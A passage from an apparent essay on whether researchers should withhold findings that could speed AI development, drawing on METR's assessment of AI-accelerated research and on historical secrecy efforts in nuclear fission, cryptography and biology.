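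These gaps compare scores, and a company can match a competitor's score without rediscovering anything. It can use *distillation*, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. After Anthropic tightened its defences, there was a two-month lull in strong Chinese releases, and some critics, as She recounts, took it as a sign that the accusation was true. Moonshot has credited Kimi K3's gains to its own design work, including an optimizer that appears to descend from Muon, and it released K3.1 Pro in October despite the new defences. The October release shows that Moonshot could still make progress, but not how much it had relied on distillation before.

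Labs also acquire ideas by hiring the people who have them. Jordan, for example, joined OpenAI after creating Muon. Someone who sees only the lab's next model might think the lab rediscovered the idea independently. Raschka also points out that labs may reach a given score privately long before they release a model, in which case the true gap is longer than the measured one.

This evidence supports a range of waiting times rather than a single number. Suppose a lab that still lacks the idea has the same chance of finding it each month. If the average wait is T, the lab's chance of finding the idea within time t is 1 − e^(−t/T).

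| Average wait | Found within 6 months | Within a year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 78% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1 year | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 3 years | 15% | 28% | 49% |

A wait of four months is about right for a result that a lab knows is possible and badly wants. Three years suits an idea like rotary embeddings, under the conditions of 2017 to 2021. The student's trick probably falls in between, since labs search hard for cheaper training but may not think to look at this group of components. If the lab would take a year on average to find the trick, and plans a year ahead, the student would keep a little over a third of the leverage the trick would have if the lab could never find it.

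### What changes when AI does part of the research

The waiting times date from when people did nearly all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at how much this has changed. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including unreleased models' scores.

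METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, according to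 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

If progress has doubled, the search for new methods must have sped up by more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training computation and on methods that make better use of it, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". Computation is growing no faster than before, so the multipliers must account for the whole acceleration. Cotra estimates that they are improving 2 to 3 times as fast.

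Finding multipliers takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simplest model, which weights the two equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computation. With computation fixed, labour has to grow fourfold to double the pace and ninefold to triple it. Cotra then allows for new ideas getting harder to find, and arrives at roughly 10 times as much effective labour. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

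The figure of 2 to 3 is the one that matters to the student. If a lab finds new methods two to three times as fast, an average wait of a year falls to between four and six months, and the chance that it finds a given idea within a year rises from 63 percent to between 86 and 95 percent. For an idea with an average wait of three years, that chance rises from 28 percent to between 49 and 63 percent. The most that permanent silence could achieve also shrinks, from five weeks to about two and a half if the pace of progress doubles.

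This reasoning treats all ideas alike, and they probably aren't. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. In the speedrun, shallow and moderate changes produced about a 21-fold gain, and deep changes and breakthroughs, including Muon, multiplied that by only about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. AI research agents seem well suited to finding shallow and moderate changes, because they can try thousands of variations. A lab may therefore take longer to find a deep idea than a small saving like the student's. But METR's researchers also heard of "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon do more of the most important work too, so this difference may not last.

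Anthropic's handling of the assessment is evidence that labs think ideas matter. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, to avoid accelerating other developers. Hiding this information would have little point if every competitor were about to find the same information.

The redactions make an outsider's decision harder. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration shows clearly only when its unreleased models are included. On public models alone, one could argue that its pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. A student who studies only published models may therefore withhold a method that the leading lab already uses. Withholding it wouldn't slow that lab, though it may slow the labs that are trying to catch up.

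### Research with a lab's own assistant

Outsiders have better tools too. A student who once needed a month to write and run a set of experiments can now hand much of that work to an AI agent and test more ideas without a large team. The labs still have an advantage, because they use stronger unreleased models and far more computing power. When METR had six AI models work on the speedrun, the models made only small contributions, though developers have since released better models.

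An assistant also makes the student's ideas less distinctive. If the student asks a popular model how to make training cheaper and gets a useful suggestion, other people who ask similar questions may get the same one, including the lab's own researchers. If an idea came mostly from a lab's model, the lab can probably get it easily too. Withholding makes more sense for an idea that depends on something the student noticed and the assistant did not suggest.

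Even then, the student may hand the idea to a lab by discussing it with the lab's AI. The risk depends on the product and its settings. In 2025 OpenAI could train on conversations in consumer versions of ChatGPT unless the user opted out, but by default it did not train on data from its business products or API. That August, Anthropic began asking individual Claude users whether it could train on their chats. It would keep the data of those who agreed for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. Business customers stayed under separate terms. Because such terms can change quickly, a researcher with a sensitive idea should read the current ones for the exact product, including what happens to conversations that a safety filter flags or that the user rates.

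Even when a lab has permission to train on a chat, its engineers are unlikely to notice one conversation among many millions, and a model may learn nothing usable from a single mention. But labs now use their models to generate research ideas, so a lab's staff could later get the method from a model trained on the student's explanation, with no sign of where it came from. Neither the student nor the lab would be likely to notice. A student who discusses the idea in twenty sessions, with working code and test results, runs a larger risk than one who mentions it once.

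The safest alternative is an open-weight model on hardware that the researcher controls. Such a model is about three months behind the best public ones by Raschka's measure, which is a small disadvantage for most research. The hardware is a bigger obstacle, because the strongest open models need several expensive chips, and a student who rents them has to trust the company that owns them. A smaller model on a university machine would be weaker but keep the conversation away from the labs.

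## Can scientists keep an agreement to hold back results? Nuclear fission and cryptography

One person's silence achieves little if several people have the same result, so they need to agree to keep it private. Physicists tried this in 1939, when they realised that splitting uranium atoms might lead to a bomb. The attempt failed within weeks, but a second one succeeded the following year. Cryptographers, who design and attack codes, reached a looser arrangement with the US government in the 1980s. In December 2026, two AI labs announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet and would keep the details private.

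### Szilard's proposal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England in 1933, thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. If a neutron (a particle in an atom's nucleus) struck a nucleus and made it release two more neutrons, those two could strike other nuclei, and the number of reactions would double at each step. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart (1976) used private papers and interviews to piece together what Szilard did next. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he wrote to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

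Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard's idea. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They suspected that he wanted the patent to make money, and they believed that secrecy would corrupt science by shielding mistakes from criticism. Szilard had foreseen this difficulty and warned Lindemann that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

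In January 1939 Szilard was in New York without a job when he learned that scientists in Europe had split uranium with neutrons, a process called *fission*. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also saw that fission might start a chain reaction, but he thought it unlikely. When Szilard proposed secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that when he asked why, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote when one might die of it. Both Fermi and Szilard thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an improbable danger and Szilard by preparing for it.

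On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whom he expected to be working on the same question. He explained that if fission released more than one neutron, extremely dangerous bombs might become possible, and physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He did not ask Joliot to do anything yet, but promised to send a cable if he and his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was. He did not mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect that he would publish first if they waited. When weeks passed without a cable, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

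### The refusal from Paris

By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons, about two each time by their estimate. German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The physicists were alarmed, but they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then met Fermi and pressed him to hold the papers back. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing.

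Almost immediately they learned that Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could continue. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

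Szilard's friends did not wait for Pegram and sent Halban a telegram on 31 March that set out a full scheme. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee who was close to Halban, signed it. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to record the date of each discovery and protect the author's priority. The journals would not print the papers until it was clear that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

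The group won allies quickly. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two prominent British physicists, promised their support, and the group expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that physicists could hide important results from military experts, but he still drafted a letter asking his own institute to wait. Physicists at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, who were also studying neutrons from uranium, agreed to withhold future papers, as did Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois. The most useful recruit was John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, because nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office. He could put anyone else who submitted work on fission neutrons in touch with the group.

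Joliot turned the scheme down in early April. His team later remembered several reasons, which Weart sets out:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact without precedent. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community were behind it. A letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American would have carried more weight.
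- If others published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought a much nearer prospect than a bomb.
- Copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, whose scientists already knew that fission mattered.
- The secret seemed to be out. An American news service had described the French result as a confirmation of something that the Carnegie group had announced in February.

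The last reason was mistaken, because the Carnegie group had seen neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable and asked again, but Joliot replied that he favoured publishing immediately. A better-known organiser might also have overcome the second objection, but the others would have remained. The fourth was hard to answer, because if the agreement could not keep results from Germany, the French would have given up their lead for no benefit.

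Pegram did not know how much support Szilard had gathered outside France, and decided that secrecy was hopeless. Szilard later blamed a further misunderstanding. On a visit to Illinois, Rabi had discovered that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia experiments, and took this as proof that the news had spread. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet. A written list of who knew the secret, like those Conjecture later required, would have quickly cleared this up.

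On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. It convinced many physicists that one was a real possibility, and within weeks it had helped to start official research in at least two countries, Britain and Germany, that were soon at war with each other. George Thomson warned the British government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The news may also have encouraged Soviet physicists to approach their Academy of Sciences.

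### Would silence have forced Joliot to join?

When Fermi wanted to publish after the first French paper, Szilard argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot "would have to come around". Columbia could read Joliot's results in the journals, but Joliot would not see Columbia's unless he stopped publishing too. Szilard expected this disadvantage to persuade Joliot to accept that condition sooner or later.

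A researcher who hands over a single idea loses leverage once the other side has it. Szilard had in mind a continuing exchange of results, which avoids this problem because either side could stop sending manuscripts as soon as the other published, without needing a contract or a court.

Nobody found out whether the pressure on the French would have worked, because Pegram released the Columbia papers after about a month, before the French could have felt any disadvantage. Events over the following year suggest that the pressure would have been weak at first. The French had made the key measurement before Columbia published anything, so they hardly depended on American results. According to Szilard, no one in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, so Columbia would have had little to withhold. Meanwhile,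 the French published a study of uranium mixed with water. Szilard worked out from it that such a mixture came very close to sustaining a chain reaction, which he had not been able to conclude from his own experiment with Fermi.

By the spring of 1940, Joliot would have had much to gain from access to American results, because researchers at Columbia had learned that carbon could be used to build a reactor, while the French were committed to a much rarer material. But Szilard's method had a drawback that he didn't address. Joliot would have kept publishing until he gave in, and German scientists could read *Nature* as easily as those at Columbia could. Pressure that took a year to work would have been little use, because a single paper could do the damage in two weeks.

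A group of AI researchers who shared unpublished results only with labs that accepted their conditions would face the same problem. A lab that refused would fall behind only if the group regularly found things that the lab's own, much larger staff did not.

### How the physicists kept silent in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing almost as before. With Albert Einstein's help, Szilard had persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, and he hoped it would also deal with secrecy. He had realized that withholding papers hurt young physicists more than established ones, so he suggested to Briggs that those who did so before they were well known should be compensated, perhaps with extra salary. Briggs's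 committee did very little. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

By then Szilard had withheld a paper of his own. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations that pointed to a strong possibility of building a working reactor, and asked the editor to delay printing. Weart describes this as the one step entirely within Szilard's power. Szilard recalled that he also used the paper to bargain. He had heard nothing from Washington for months, so he and Einstein told the government that the paper would appear unless officials asked him to withhold it and took some action. Einstein's letter on the subject reached Roosevelt. At the committee's next meeting, officials asked Szilard to defer publication, and the $6,000 they had promised for experiments arrived that spring.

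The threat may not have been the only cause, since Pegram was lobbying the navy at the same time, but this is a rare case of a scientist using an unpublished idea to change an institution's conduct. The threat could work because the government did not want the idea published. An AI lab usually would want that, so if the student threatened to publish the cheaper training method, the lab could wait for the paper, unless it cared a great deal about having the method before its competitors.

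That spring the physicists also had three discoveries to protect, and each presented a different difficulty.

The first concerned carbon. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause more fission, and a good moderator absorbs very few of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found that it was extremely low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and agreed only after Pegram, who had changed his mind about secrecy, asked him to. Szilard also persuaded Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back his doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium, which was already in proof. In 1940, Anderson therefore made the sacrifice that the student with the training method would make by withholding it, and he did so during a war scare, at a senior colleague's request.

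In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper about the common form of uranium, which does not sustain a chain reaction. Turner predicted that in a reactor it would absorb neutrons and turn in several steps into a new element that could sustain one. That element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official system for withholding papers existed. None did yet, but Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

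The third discovery was published on 15 June, when the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, of Berkeley, reporting that they had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in Turner's sequence. McMillan and Abelson hadn't connected their work with fission, so they broke no promise by publishing it. An agreement that relies on each author to recognise a dangerous result will fail when an author doesn't know what the result could be used for. In such cases, someone with a wider view has to see the paper before it is published.

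Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already arranging this. He had known Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another of the Hungarian group, for years and had discussed the problem with them at length. He had also just joined the National Academy of Sciences, and at a meeting of its research council in early June he argued for censorship. The council made him chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications. On his own initiative, he began writing to journal editors, proposing that they send every paper touching on fission to his committee before printing it. The committee would send each paper to a few experts, let journals publish harmless work, and circulate the rest only to a limited number of people. Authors would keep their claim to priority, because Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public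 spirit.

Some editors had reservations, but they agreed. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks, well before the United States entered the war in December 1941, Breit's committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission. The government had taken no part.

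### Did the silence matter?

Weart thinks the decision to withhold Fermi's measurement of carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water instead. They never obtained enough of it to build a working reactor. They would have seen their mistake if Fermi's figure had been published.

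Later historical work makes this less certain. The German measurement, by Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, went wrong because their graphite was impure. Another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and reported this to the army. The historian Mark Walker has argued that army officials knew very pure graphite might work but thought it too expensive to make when they expected heavy water from occupied Norway. If so, they already had reason to suspect what the American figure would have shown them. The figure might still have changed their decision, since they could have justified the expense more easily once Fermi had vouched for the material. But Germany's failure to build a reactor had other causes too, including shortages and a modest budget, so the silence explains at most part of it.

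Keeping the Columbia figure private also misled the people the physicists most wanted to help. Halban and Kowarski escaped to Britain when France fell, and the British followed them in treating carbon as an unlikely choice. A researcher who withholds a result from careless labs risks misleading careful ones too, unless they can be told privately.

In 1942 the silence itself led Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, to guess that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. He had looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make about uranium. He found none, and noticed that the Americans who used to write about fission had stopped publishing on it. He wrote to Stalin with his suspicion. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so Flerov's letter was not the only warning, but his reasoning is a clear example of the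 inference that Bostrom later warned about.

Breit's system made such an inference easy because it removed a whole subject from the journals at once. One missing paper on neural networks would go unnoticed among the thousands that researchers post each month, but people at the labs would ask why if every well-known interpretability group stopped publishing in the same summer.

### Why 1940 succeeded where 1939 failed

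Much the same people wanted secrecy in both years, and they wanted it for the same reason. The circumstances around them had changed.

| | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | War seemed likely, but most physicists expected no bomb for many years | German armies were defeating France |
| The organiser | Refugees with little standing in the eyes of the French | A member of the National Academy of Sciences with a committee behind him |
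| The journals | One American editor had joined, and British journals were expected to | Editors sent papers on fission to the committee |
| Credit | The date on which a journal received the paper | The same date, with later publication and public thanks |
| Who still had to agree | Laboratories in at least four countries | American laboratories, since those in the warring countries were already silent |

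A simple model shows how these changes worked together. Suppose a group is deciding whether to stay silent or publish at once. Let G be what it gains from silence if every other group also keeps quiet, L what it loses in credit and funding if somebody else publishes first, and q its estimate of the chance that all the others keep quiet. Silence is then worth qG − (1 − q)L more than publishing, so the group should stay silent only if

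q > L/(G + L)

In 1939 the French saw little to gain from holding back, because they thought a bomb was remote and expected the results to leak anyway. They also had a lot to lose. If L was four times G, they needed to be more than 80 percent sure that everyone else would hold back, and they were much less sure than that. The war raised G, and Breit's promise of later publication with the original date reduced L. If G became four times L, confidence of just over 20 percent would have been enough. The editors' cooperation also raised q, since a physicist who wanted to publish anyway would have had trouble finding an American journal to print the paper.

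The numbers are invented, but the model helps to explain why Szilard's pleading achieved so little in 1939. He argued about G, the danger of a bomb, with people whose doubts were largely about q and L. The model also suggests that AI researchers are worst placed on q. They can protect credit fairly easily with time-stamped records, but they can do little about q because no editor in John Tate's position can keep a paper from the public. A doctoral student can put one online in an afternoon.

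Breit's arrangement also did not have to last long on its own, because the government took over the research and imposed its own secrecy. A peacetime agreement would lack this advantage. Szilard and Teller, who had pressed hard for silence, later argued strongly for open publication.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The problem arose again in cryptography in the 1970s, this time without a war to settle it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government and protects American ones, had long been almost alone in studying the subject until academics began to publish. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, showed how two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. A year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, a practical system for doing so.

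In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published some of this work. He warned that discussing it at an international conference might violate arms export law, which classed encryption equipment as a weapon. Meyer turned out to work for the NSA, though the agency said he had written on his own initiative. The RSA researchers stopped mailing copies of their paper for several months while lawyers considered the matter. At a conference that October, Hellman presented work by two of his graduate students in their place, because a professor could better withstand a legal fight. The papers were still published.

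The NSA also used a law that lets the government keep patent applications secret. In 1978 it obtained a secrecy order against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device. The government withdrew the order after a public outcry. The Justice Department had meanwhile advised that using the export rules to restrain scientists' ideas was probably unconstitutional. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, with members from universities and the NSA, recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could ignore its advice or choose not to send their papers. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented.

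Over the following years, a number of researchers sent in their papers, and the agency asked for changes to only a few. The arrangement therefore caused little trouble and held back little work. A case from 1989 shows its limits. Ralph Merkle, one of the two students Hellman had spoken for in 1977, had designed two new ciphers at Xerox, and the company submitted his paper for review. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, complied. But one of the paper's outside readers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed government control of cryptography, and he put it on the internet.

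Review faded because less and less cryptographic work depended on it. Cryptographers founded their own international association and conferences, which did not require the NSA's approval. Researchers abroad had no reason to consult an American spy agency, and companies increasingly wanted strong encryption to sell. The NSA and many cryptographers also had conflicting aims, a problem Breit never faced because the physicists and their reviewers feared the same enemy. Part of the NSA's job was to read other people's messages, which a strong public cipher made harder, while many cryptographers believed that such a cipher made everyone else safer. When the agency objected to a paper, it often could not explain why without revealing what it knew, so the author had to take its word. In terms of the model, G was small or even negative for most of the people whose cooperation the scheme needed.

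### Two labs and one secret

By 2026 AI systems were finding weaknesses in cryptography. The companies that owned them had to decide what to publish, and they treated some results differently from others. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

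Anthropic took more care with its next results, on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several new standards intended to withstand quantum computers are based on them. On 16 November, Anthropic gave the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers, most of them academics, who advise on how to disclose a break. Anthropic published the results two weeks later, and CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The new attack exploits the structure of certain lattices and would matter if the standards were scaled up in a particular way. Against the current standards, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from practical. It would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer to break even the smallest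 versions.

CIRG resembles Breit's committee in that outside experts see a sensitive result before the public does, but it has much less power. Breit could stop a paper because the editors had agreed to follow him, while CIRG sees only what a lab chooses to show it and can only give advice. Still, CIRG's two weeks were useful because readers learned about the attack and found out that it was harmless at the same time. The group also urged labs to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had tried, because this information helps defenders and is of little use to attackers.

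The most serious finding was handled differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's new standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. Both promised to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

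This was closer to the usual practice in computer security than to Szilard's scheme. A defence already exists, so the silence only needs to last until people have had time to switch to it. The statement is also public and gives a reason for the silence, whereas the physicists in 1940 concealed the fact that they were withholding anything.

The disclosure was still messy. Before any announcement, rumours had circulated that labs were sitting on discoveries of this kind. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had guessed that labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells". On 2 December the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for the move to new standards to speed up immediately. The same day, it joined two other government bodies in denying that there was any immediate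 and widespread threat (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Cryptocurrencies plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) attributes increasingly dire speculation to the lack of detail. Neither the companies nor the government had named the affected systems or said whether the flaws weakened them or broke them completely, so outsiders could not check this reassurance as they could the one about lattices.

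Some of the speculation led to calls to restrict AI companies' research on cryptography. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer and a founder of a company that sells encryption products, opposed them. She supports caution in disclosing a discovery when people need time to protect systems in use, but she opposes slowing down discovery itself because nobody can count on confining mathematics to one country or a handful of labs (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

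The two companies could keep their secret more easily than the physicists of 1939, and much more easily than a scattered group of AI researchers, because each company knew of only one other party that might reveal it. If each holder has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, a company can be 90 percent sure of silence from one other holder, but only 73 percent sure of silence from three. At the 80 percent threshold in the earlier example, a pair would stay silent but a group of four would not.

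Each company also employs the people who know about the discovery, so it can limit access and hold them to contracts, whereas Szilard could only appeal to Fermi's sense of fairness. Neither company depends on publications, so a delay does it little harm, and announcing the discovery together let them share the credit without revealing the method. The government gave them a common contact who knew what both had found. Both run systems that the weaknesses might expose, and both would rather avoid limits on their research. Secrecy also keeps the methods from competitors, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the companies' restraint comes from public spirit.

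None of this binds anyone else. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that there are labs outside the United States. By announcing their findings, the companies also told every rival that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, much as OpenAI showed DeepSeek that a reasoning model was possible by releasing o1. They are counting on the world to change its codes before someone else uses that knowledge to find the weaknesses.

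They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless the safeguards can recognise legitimate research, independent cryptographers who rely on those models may find it harder to discover the same weaknesses or check the companies' public statements.

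## Do moratoria and dual-use rules change what gets published? The record in biology

Biologists have more often tried to act before there are results, by agreeing not to do certain experiments or by refusing to fund them, whereas physicists and cryptographers mostly argued about existing results. The best-known attempt to withhold finished biology papers began in December 2011 and failed within four months.

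Biology also has the most developed rules on *dual-use research of concern* (DURC), the US government's term for life-science research that people could readily misapply to cause serious harm. These rules usually take effect when a scientist applies for a grant, much earlier than the review by Breit's committee, which read papers on fission after physicists had written them.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

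In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In 1973 scientists at a conference voted to raise the risks of such experiments with the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee.

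Berg and ten colleagues replied with a letter in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the risks were better understood. They could not enforce this, but no breach is known.

Szilard had failed with a similar appeal in 1939, when he was a refugee without a job. Berg's co-signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique, so the scientists most likely to do the experiments first had promised not to do them. Few other laboratories could. The letter also left most research in the field unrestricted and proposed an international meeting early the next year, so a scientist who complied could expect a short wait.

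About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and ended the moratorium after seven months. They recommended instead that precautions match an experiment's estimated risk, and they still ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976. It relaxed the rules within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated.

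Researchers found it harder to follow the rules once they had more to gain from breaking them. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified for such work. The team destroyed the material and started again.

The moratorium held back no results and could delay papers only by delaying experiments. Berg's letter publicly named the experiments that worried its signatories. Pausing those experiments suited the danger they had in mind, an accident with a living organism. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting left deliberate misuse off the agenda. A moratorium of this kind would not help the student with the cheaper training method, who has already come across the idea while studying something else.

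### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams found that they could alter the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between mammals in the laboratory. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. NIH helped fund the work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, but Fouchier had already described his results at a conference that September.

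The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes the board's response. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out parts of the methods. It also wanted someone to give researchers with a legitimate need access to the missing parts. This was a form of conditional sharing, in which access depended on who the reader was.

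Nobody had the authority or the means to carry out the plan. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that, according to legal advice, it had no power to redact papers. The government could not require anyone to withhold the missing parts either. Influenza and public health experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 saw no practical way to share the details confidentially with scattered laboratories and health agencies. They also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed, since the methods were not new. Critics replied that the outcome was never in doubt because the organisers had invited so many influenza virologists.

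In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and additional information about the research. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing one and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other. Both had appeared by the end of June.

The board reversed itself partly because it had no workable alternative, so the reversal doesn't show that the papers were harmless. That year, *Nature*'s editors made it general policy not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, its editor, told the National Academies that redaction stops other scientists from checking and extending a result. He also asked who would hold the missing data, who would choose the readers, and how a university could keep such data confidential.

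US export controls make partial secrecy harder still. They generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish freely, but a scientist who voluntarily accepts limits on communication can lose the exemption. Someone who holds back one section of a paper may therefore need a licence to discuss that section with a foreign colleague, which they would not need if they published everything.

The researchers found it easier to stop experimenting. In January 2012, 39 influenza scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such work and kept it up for about a year. After a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the government stopped funding certain *gain-of-function* experiments on influenza and two other kinds of virus. These experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. The funding pause lasted until December 2017.

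### The call not to build mirror organisms

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses only one form in its DNA and only one in its proteins. A *mirror organism* would use the opposite forms throughout, and nobody has made one.

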